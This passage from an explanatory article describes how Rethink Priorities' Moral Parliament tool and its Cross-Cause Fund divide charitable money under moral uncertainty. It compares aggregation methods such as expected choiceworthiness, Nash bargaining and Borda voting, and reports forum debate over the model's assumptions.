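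Hänni and Popper (2023) make a more general argument for averaging, using a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. They argue that any rational procedure for a single decision under moral uncertainty is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the theories' scores. If they are right, something like MEC is hard to avoid. But users still have to choose the weights, and deciding whether B's scores should be ten times larger amounts to choosing B's weight.

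### Bargaining

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, gets around the problem of units. In the example, it looks for the allocation that maximises

(A's gain)^0.40 × (B's gain)^0.35 × (C's gain)^0.25

Dividing B's scores by ten shrinks this product by the same factor for every allocation, so the best allocation is still 26/33/41. Splitting a worldview into two identical copies makes no difference either.

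The disadvantage is that gains have to be measured from a baseline, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. For two people negotiating, it is what each gets if the talks fail. A donor's moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no such outcome to use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst result for each theory, a lottery in which each theory gets its way with a probability equal to its credence, and doing nothing, but they find none of them uniquely compelling.

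The figures above set the disagreement point at zero. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the tool's version as starting from the Moral Marketplace allocation and moving only to allocations that improve on it. With the donor's scores, the allocation would stay at 40/35/25, because any change makes at least one worldview worse off. Moving to 26/33/41, for example, would raise C's score from 2.9 to 4.4 but lower A's from 5 to 4.2. Changing the disagreement point alone therefore reduces tuberculosis from 41% of the budget to 25%.

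Bargaining from each worldview's own share is more useful when there is a good compromise. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, three options score 1, 0.7 and 0 under one theory and 0, 0.7 and 1 under another. If the donor is equally confident in both theories and splits the money between the first and last options, the result scores 0.5 under each. Putting everything into the middle option would score 0.7 under both. Similarly, the two theories that would waste their shares on a fertility programme and a contraception programme could agree to buy malaria nets. Moral Marketplace on its own allows no such deals, but it is simple and prevents any worldview from taking over another's share. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a similar idea.

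Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two further problems for Nash bargaining. The first is that it doesn't really favour splitting the money. With constant returns, it treats a 60/40 split between two causes as no better than a lottery that gives the whole budget to the first cause with a 60% chance and to the second otherwise. People who want to split their donations usually don't want a lottery instead.

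The second is that the answer can depend on whether a donor makes several decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but gives much more weight to reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping homeless people but gives much more weight to not killing. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin both times. If she bargains over them together, each choice follows the theory that gives it more weight, so she lets the two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. A donor who runs separate parliaments for health and animal budgets could similarly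 get a different answer from one who combines them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that Nash bargaining was worse than at least one version of MEC, the one that first puts the theories on a common scale. By 2023 they considered the question open. The best reason to prefer bargaining is probably that it better prevents a very unlikely theory with enormous stakes from dominating the decision. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that such a theory can still dominate if the disagreement point is bad enough for the other theories.

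### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities tried the tool on a parliament modelled roughly on the effective altruism community. In the 2019 EA Survey, 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other kinds of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology, and 9.5% chose something else. About a quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that we should reduce suffering and that adding pleasure has no value.

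The team gave two-thirds of the seats to utilitarians, with a quarter of those seats going to negative utilitarians. The two largest blocs both count present and future individuals equally but differ in how much weight they give to goods other than pleasure, which mostly favour humans. Views that focus on the near term, on people who already exist or on avoiding risk got fewer seats. The team gave many of the remaining seats to egalitarianism to represent people who focus mainly on animals. This is a loose fit, since someone can care about animals without being an egalitarian. The survey also didn't show how unsure each respondent was.

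The delegates considered nine projects:

- **Global health and development:** tuberculosis treatment, direct cash transfers and just treatment of humans
- **Animal welfare:** lawyers for chickens, shrimp welfare and happier animals now
- **Global catastrophic risk:** the Cassandra Fund (which campaigns for safety laws by raising public awareness of existential threats), pandemics and AI

| Method | Result |
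|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Strongly favours the catastrophic risk projects |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice | Everything to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Something for each cause area, but surprisingly little for standard global health |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread, with very similar results for both |

The team reported no results for Borda or maximin. The reported runs assumed diminishing returns, which explains part of the spreading, but the same general patterns appeared without that assumption.

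All these results come from the same delegates and projects, so knowing exactly what effective altruists believe would not settle whether they should fund AI safety, shrimp welfare or a mix of projects. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* suggests that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of moral theory, particularly for people who have low credence in each of many theories. The team's *Cross-Cause Fund* combines several methods because none is universally accepted as correct. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which methods to include and how much weight to give each.

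### Making one project ten times larger

The result can also depend on factors other than moral views and aggregation methods. Rethink Priorities tested this by raising the scale of the Cassandra Fund. At the default settings, the fund's scale is over 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and over ten times that of shrimp welfare, yet it doesn't rank particularly highly under most worldviews and comes only sixth under total utilitarianism. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

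The team then made the scale ten times larger. Many more worldviews strongly favoured the fund, and so did MEC and Nash bargaining. Approval voting still didn't, because it favours projects that are acceptable to many worldviews, and some worldviews give no weight to the size of the future. For example, the fund's score doesn't change on the view that only people alive now matter.

The Nash bargaining result changed because raising the scale of a single project makes it more attractive relative to the others within each worldview that values it. Dividing all of B's scores by ten had no effect on the result because it kept those scores in the same proportion to one another.

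An estimate of such a project's scale could easily be off by a factor of ten. The value of preventing a catastrophe depends on how many people would live in the future, how well they would live, and whether the fund deserves credit for all or only part of the future it protects. Other settings also have large effects. When the team assumed that the fund had no downsides and a 10% chance of success, about half of the worldviews ranked it first even with a fairly modest scale. With a large enough scale, Artists Without Borders, an arts charity, ranked first in almost every worldview except negative utilitarianism.

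Rethink Priorities concludes that, for worldviews popular in effective altruism, key factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral ones. The team spent many hours discussing the settings and found it hard to agree on them, even though the tool was mainly educational. It also chose the default scales partly because they made the worldviews rank the projects intuitively. That is reasonable for a teaching tool, but it makes a ranking from the default settings weak evidence about which project is better, since the team's intuitions helped to produce it.

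## How the tools have been used since 2024

Since 2024, people have discussed the two tools, adapted the Moral Parliament for research, and given money through a fund that grew out of both. There are no public figures for how many people have used either tool, and no donor appears to have publicly described using one to divide a budget. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* lists improvements to its digital tools for donors among the organization's most influential lines of work, but it also includes an appeal for donations.

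Prospective users who wanted to use the beta version for advising donors told the team it was too complex to use with them. Some people wouldn't know the moral theories in it, and others wouldn't know how to put a number on their confidence in a worldview. In a proposal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects, Rethink Priorities asked for funding for up to a month of staff time to add a short quiz, a simpler interface and better documentation. It isn't clear whether anyone funded the proposal. A quiz for donors appeared in 2026 as part of a different tool.

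### Parliaments for other questions

The team also lets users adapt the Moral Parliament by saving it as a spreadsheet, replacing the worldviews, the projects and the dimensions on which they are scored, and loading the result back into the tool. Users can't change the aggregation methods. Four ready-made parliaments serve as examples of such adaptations.

One parliament divides money among farmed chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. Its delegates can disagree about which animals are sentient, how much welfare each is capable of, and how likely projects are to succeed. In an invented example, $1,000 could spare either 1,000 hens or 100,000 shrimp the same hardship. A delegate who gives a hen a weight of 0.2 and a shrimp 0.01 scores the hen project at 200 and the shrimp project at 1,000. Another delegate gives hens the same weight but a shrimp only 0.001, and so scores the shrimp project at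 100. Even a donor who has chosen to fund animal welfare needs a way to combine these views.

A second parliament covers charities assessed by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. Some of its delegates think that no amount of extra income could make up for a lost life. Rethink Priorities points out that taking the median of everyone's moral weights would give these delegates very little influence, while MEC or approval voting could give them much more. A third parliament, on how effective altruism should grow as a movement, is more speculative and mainly a template.

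The fourth is about healthcare. Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements* applies one set of worldviews to three groups of hypothetical projects. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using the tool in this way to support democratic decisions about health budgets. Meetings of citizens can be expensive and slow, and a few confident people can dominate them. A simulated parliament avoids those problems, but unlike citizens, its hypothetical delegates can't change their minds after hearing from a patient. All four authors belong to the team behind the tool, so the paper is weak evidence that other researchers have adopted it.

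### Should anyone be confident about one cause?

Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, used the Moral Parliament in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025) to argue that nobody should be very confident that a particular cause is best. Davis gave equal credence to every worldview in the tool and picked three projects from each of global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk. In other runs, Davis left out Nietzscheanism, kept only the consequentialist worldviews, or gave unequal credences to a set of popular views.

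The choice of aggregation method could determine which cause received most of the money. With the same credences and projects, each of the three causes received at least 75% of the money under some method, and sometimes nearly 100%.

Davis then added a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest management practices. In the consequentialist run, this substantially changed the result under Borda voting and slightly changed the other results. A new project can move money between existing projects as well as take a little from each.

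The donor with 40%, 35% and 25% credence in worldviews A, B and C illustrates this. Under Borda, tuberculosis beat pandemics by 125 points to 105. Suppose the donor adds a project to detect asteroids, which A ranks second, C third and B last. A first place is now worth three points instead of two, so pandemics gets 205 points, tuberculosis 185 and the asteroid project 105. The whole budget moves from tuberculosis to pandemics, although every worldview still ranks those two in the same order. This is a good reason to be wary of Borda, but it doesn't make choosing between tuberculosis and pandemics any harder.

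Most of Davis's case is philosophical. One example is population ethics, which concerns the value of creating people. In a 2013 thesis, the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared five views across a dozen test cases and found that every view had at least one implausible implication. Choosing a view means deciding which implausible implications to accept, and Davis doubts that anyone can be 90% sure of a view on that kind of evidence. Davis also imagines ten rival theories about the origin of life, which experts have disputed for decades and have little hope of settling by experiment. An outsider shouldn't put much more than 10% credence in any of them, and Davis thinks many debates behind cause prioritisation are similar.

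The evidence for particular aggregation methods may be weaker still, since philosophers have studied them in detail only since about 2000. Davis also shows that MEC can give an unlikely theory most of the weight. Suppose a donor has 10% credence in contractualism, which judges acts by whether people could reasonably reject them, and 0.1% credence in a version that makes the same judgements but treats everything as 100,000 times more important. After weighting by credence, the unlikely version counts 1,000 times as much as the ordinary one.

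The runs show how much the choice of method matters, as does the team's parliament of effective altruists. But the runs give the argument only limited support, because the projects are hypothetical and their default scales partly reflect the team's intuitions. If one real project were thousands of times better than the others, more of the methods might agree on it. Davis accepts that strong enough factual beliefs could justify favouring one cause, but thinks people usually shouldn't hold beliefs that strong.

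The methods aren't equally credible either. Since maximin ignores credences, for example, a donor might reasonably give its recommendation little weight.

Davis adds that someone uncertain about both moral theories and methods probably wouldn't strongly favour any of the three causes. This is partly a result of averaging. If three methods each gave 90% to a different cause and 5% to each of the others, their average would be an even split. That split would result from disagreement among the methods, so it wouldn't show that the causes were about equally good. Davis treats the uncertainty as a reason to diversify, but leaves a full defence of that step for later.

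Some readers also doubted that people need to be so uncertain. One commenter on the forum version of Davis's article, who thinks there are no objective moral truths, argued that people can reasonably form firm convictions on contested questions, such as whether creating happy people matters morally. Davis replied that this view of morality is itself too contested to be obvious.

Someone who accepts all of Davis's argument can still make some comparisons easily. For example, a charity that saves fewer lives than another for the same money is worse on almost any view.

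### From hypothetical projects to real funds

Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund on 20 May 2026. It pools donations and passes them on to eight existing funds:

- **Global health and development:** GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund
- **Animal welfare:** the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds at The Navigation Fund, one for farmed animals in general and one for cage-free campaigns
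- **Global catastrophic risk:** Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and AI safety, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity

As Rethink Priorities described the model at launch, the team estimated each fund's effects in six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and under eight attitudes to risk. It then used fourteen worldviews to convert these estimates into scores. The model divided an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, once with each of nine aggregation methods, and lowered a fund's score as that fund received more money. The final split was the average of the nine results, weighted by the team's credence in each method. For example, if the team had 60% credence in a method that gave animals half the budget and 40% in one that gave them nothing, animals would get 30%.

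Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* illustrates the scoring with GiveWell's fund, which saves 11,706, 910, 325 and 65 years of human life in the first four time periods. Under a worldview that weights those periods at 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, this effect scores about 12,900. The benefits for disability and income, with their own weights, bring the fund's total to about 20,000.

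| | 2024 tools | Cross-Cause Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to | Three cause areas, or hypothetical projects | Eight real funds |
| Diminishing returns | Curves the user chooses | A separate curve for each fund, using advice from fund managers and outside experts |
| Risk | Four decision theories in the Portfolio Builder, risk settings in the Moral Parliament | Eight risk profiles at launch |
| Scoring | The Moral Parliament multiplies a project's totals across dimensions | The model scores each effect separately and adds the results |
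| Combining worldviews | The user picks one method at a time | A weighted average of several methods |

The fund kept the Moral Parliament's central idea of combining the judgements of several worldviews. It took diminishing returns and attitudes to risk from both tools. One of its risk profiles resembles the Portfolio Builder's tails-excluded EV, but it affects only the best outcomes and has no sharp cut-off. Outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile count in full, and the weight on better outcomes then falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th.

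Adding up separate effects also fixes a problem in the Moral Parliament, which can undervalue a project that does two different kinds of good. But the new model measures only years of life, disability, income and animal suffering, and has no category for justice, which the Moral Parliament includes. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the model's non-consequentialist worldviews as proxies for what such theories would recommend, and says the model doesn't yet include virtue ethics.

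The same document describes six aggregation methods instead of nine and gives no reason for the change. It also separates the probability that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. This distinction affects risk-averse donors because helping a chicken is a gamble if it has only a 50% chance of feeling pain, but not if it certainly feels half as much pain as a human.

Donor Compass, released with the fund, lets people run a version of the model with their own assumptions. The basic version is a quiz with four main questions, and an advanced mode shows all the inputs. The tool is close to what the Manifund proposal described, but making it simple has been hard. One early user, commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement, felt the quiz covered too little and didn't explain how the answers led to the result. The same user was "baffled" by a question about AI risk and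 found the advanced mode unusable without a lot of background knowledge.

### Where the money goes

According to a commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement, the fund's split on 18 May 2026 gave 46% to animal welfare. Another commenter said that by August, animal welfare's share was 2.5 times that of global health, and AI safety's was twice that of global health and about a third of the total. That would give roughly 42% to animal welfare, 33% to AI safety and 17% to global health, leaving about 8% for biosecurity and nuclear risk. Rethink Priorities posts the current split on the fund's home page and updates it as the model changes.

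Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share for animals to their numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risk. Animals don't get the whole budget because some worldviews give them little weight, others give a lot of weight to future people, and the best animal projects can use only a limited amount of money.

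The Cross-Cause Fund allocated more than $700,000 in its first round. This is the clearest evidence that the research behind the 2024 tools has affected real donations, though it doesn't show how much each tool contributed.

The amount is also only about a third of one $2 million step in the model. Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of the giving of a "megadonor" large enough to face diminishing returns. That makes sense if the fund grows or other donors follow the same split. Otherwise, by the model's scores, a sum this small would do more good at the funds each worldview ranks highest, before their returns start to fall.

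The inputs still involve guesswork when the tools are used for real funds. After the Cross-Cause Fund announced its first distribution, Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the effective altruism forum, asked how the team had estimated the number of hens helped per dollar by The Humane League, a charity that runs cage-free campaigns. Laura Duffy replied that the team had averaged two estimates. An independent evaluator's estimate was 2 to 44 hens. The other estimate started with the charity's own figure of 2, which the team multiplied by 6 to 15 because campaigns bring reforms forward, then cut by 70% because the next dollar probably does less than past ones. The result was 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

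While answering, Duffy found that the published range wrongly ended at 22 and corrected it. Duffy also agreed that the next dollar's effect is what matters, but the best estimates the team could find were of the average effect of past spending.

### The far future as a switch

Clara Torres Latorre asked in a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement if the model was very sensitive to whether effects more than 500 years away get any weight at all. Duffy confirmed that it can be.

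One published example divides $10 million using a risk-neutral worldview that values only humans and gives effects beyond 500 years a weight of 0.10. GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000. Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹, because preventing extinction would protect everyone who might ever live, so it gets all the money. If the weight fell from 0.10 to one in a trillion, Sentinel Bio would still score more than a quadrillion times higher than GiveWell. For a risk-neutral worldview, almost any weight above zero therefore produces the same allocation.

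Attitudes to risk can reverse the result. When Rethink Priorities applied the profile that discounts the best outcomes, Sentinel Bio's score became negative and GiveWell got the full $10 million. With 80% credence in this view and 20% in the risk-neutral one, letting each view spend its own share gives $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) gives everything to Sentinel Bio, and on the published scores it would do so even with only 5% credence in the risk-neutral view.

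The Cross-Cause Fund limits this effect by mixing worldviews and methods, and by favoring bargaining methods. At launch, five of the fourteen worldviews, with 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. This is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the share for catastrophic risk depend heavily on how much credence the team gives those views.

The far-future estimates also assume that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and that the risk of extinction will fall if humanity survives that period. Duffy calls this a weakness because the risk might never fall. Rethink Priorities says on the *Cross-Cause Fund* home page that it has less confidence in the division among AI, biosecurity and nuclear work than in the rest of the allocation.

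Davis based another input, the chance that AI will make other work less valuable, on informal conversations with several people, including some at AI companies, and settled on a 40% discount for everything except AI safety. Raising the discount to 90% hardly increased the money for AI safety and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. The later methodology lets users set a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective.

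### Low weights for animals

Grilo's main complaint about Donor Compass was a gap in its quiz answers about animals. One answer gives animals no weight, and the next, "Animals matter, but much less than humans", sets a shrimp's weight at 0.1% of a human's. Grilo thinks a reasonable person could base the weight on the number of neurons, which would make it about a millionth of a human's, a thousand times lower. Davis replied that the quiz was a simplification, shaped partly by early testers' feedback, and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode.

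Someone at one in a million may get much the same allocation by answering that only humans matter. The gap is more serious for people somewhere between the two, who can't tell from the quiz whether shrimp projects deserve any of their money.

Grilo also argued that cage-free campaigns change how much land farmers use to grow feed, and that this could affect soil ants and termites more than the campaigns affect hens. Nobody knows whether the overall effect on those insects is good or bad. Duffy said the team had no framework for modelling such side effects consistently across all the funds. Grilo replied that the model already includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain.

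Duffy answered that researchers already have models of extinction risk and broadly agree that reducing it is good, whereas they don't even know whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. This is a fair reason to start with extinction risk, but a donor who is very averse to doing harm has no assurance that the effects left out of the model are small.

### Who chose the assumptions?

Nick Laing, another commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement, was concerned about the team's background. Laing had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests. In Claude's ranking, the team leaned strongly towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, and nobody had a special interest in global health. Laing thought the work was impressive, but argued that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions needs people who start from different views.

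Davis replied that the researchers on Laing's list were not the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, began in global health research, and Davis had founded a global health charity and managed an animal welfare fund. The organisation's global health researchers had also commented on the assumptions. Davis added that people from each of the three causes had accused Rethink Priorities of favouring the others, and asked critics to say which inputs were wrong.

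Examining particular inputs is a better test than counting researchers' past projects, and the team's openness makes it possible. But Laing's worry could hold even if nobody made an identifiable mistake. Many of the inputs have no clearly correct value, so a reasonable person with a different background might have chosen differently every time. Davis made some of these choices, including which aggregation methods to use, and Davis's 2025 runs suggest that few choices matter more than that one.

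Laing and Davis both wanted other groups to build competing models. Comparing the results would show how much of the allocation depends on who chose the assumptions. But they agreed that, for now, Rethink Priorities was largely alone in this work.
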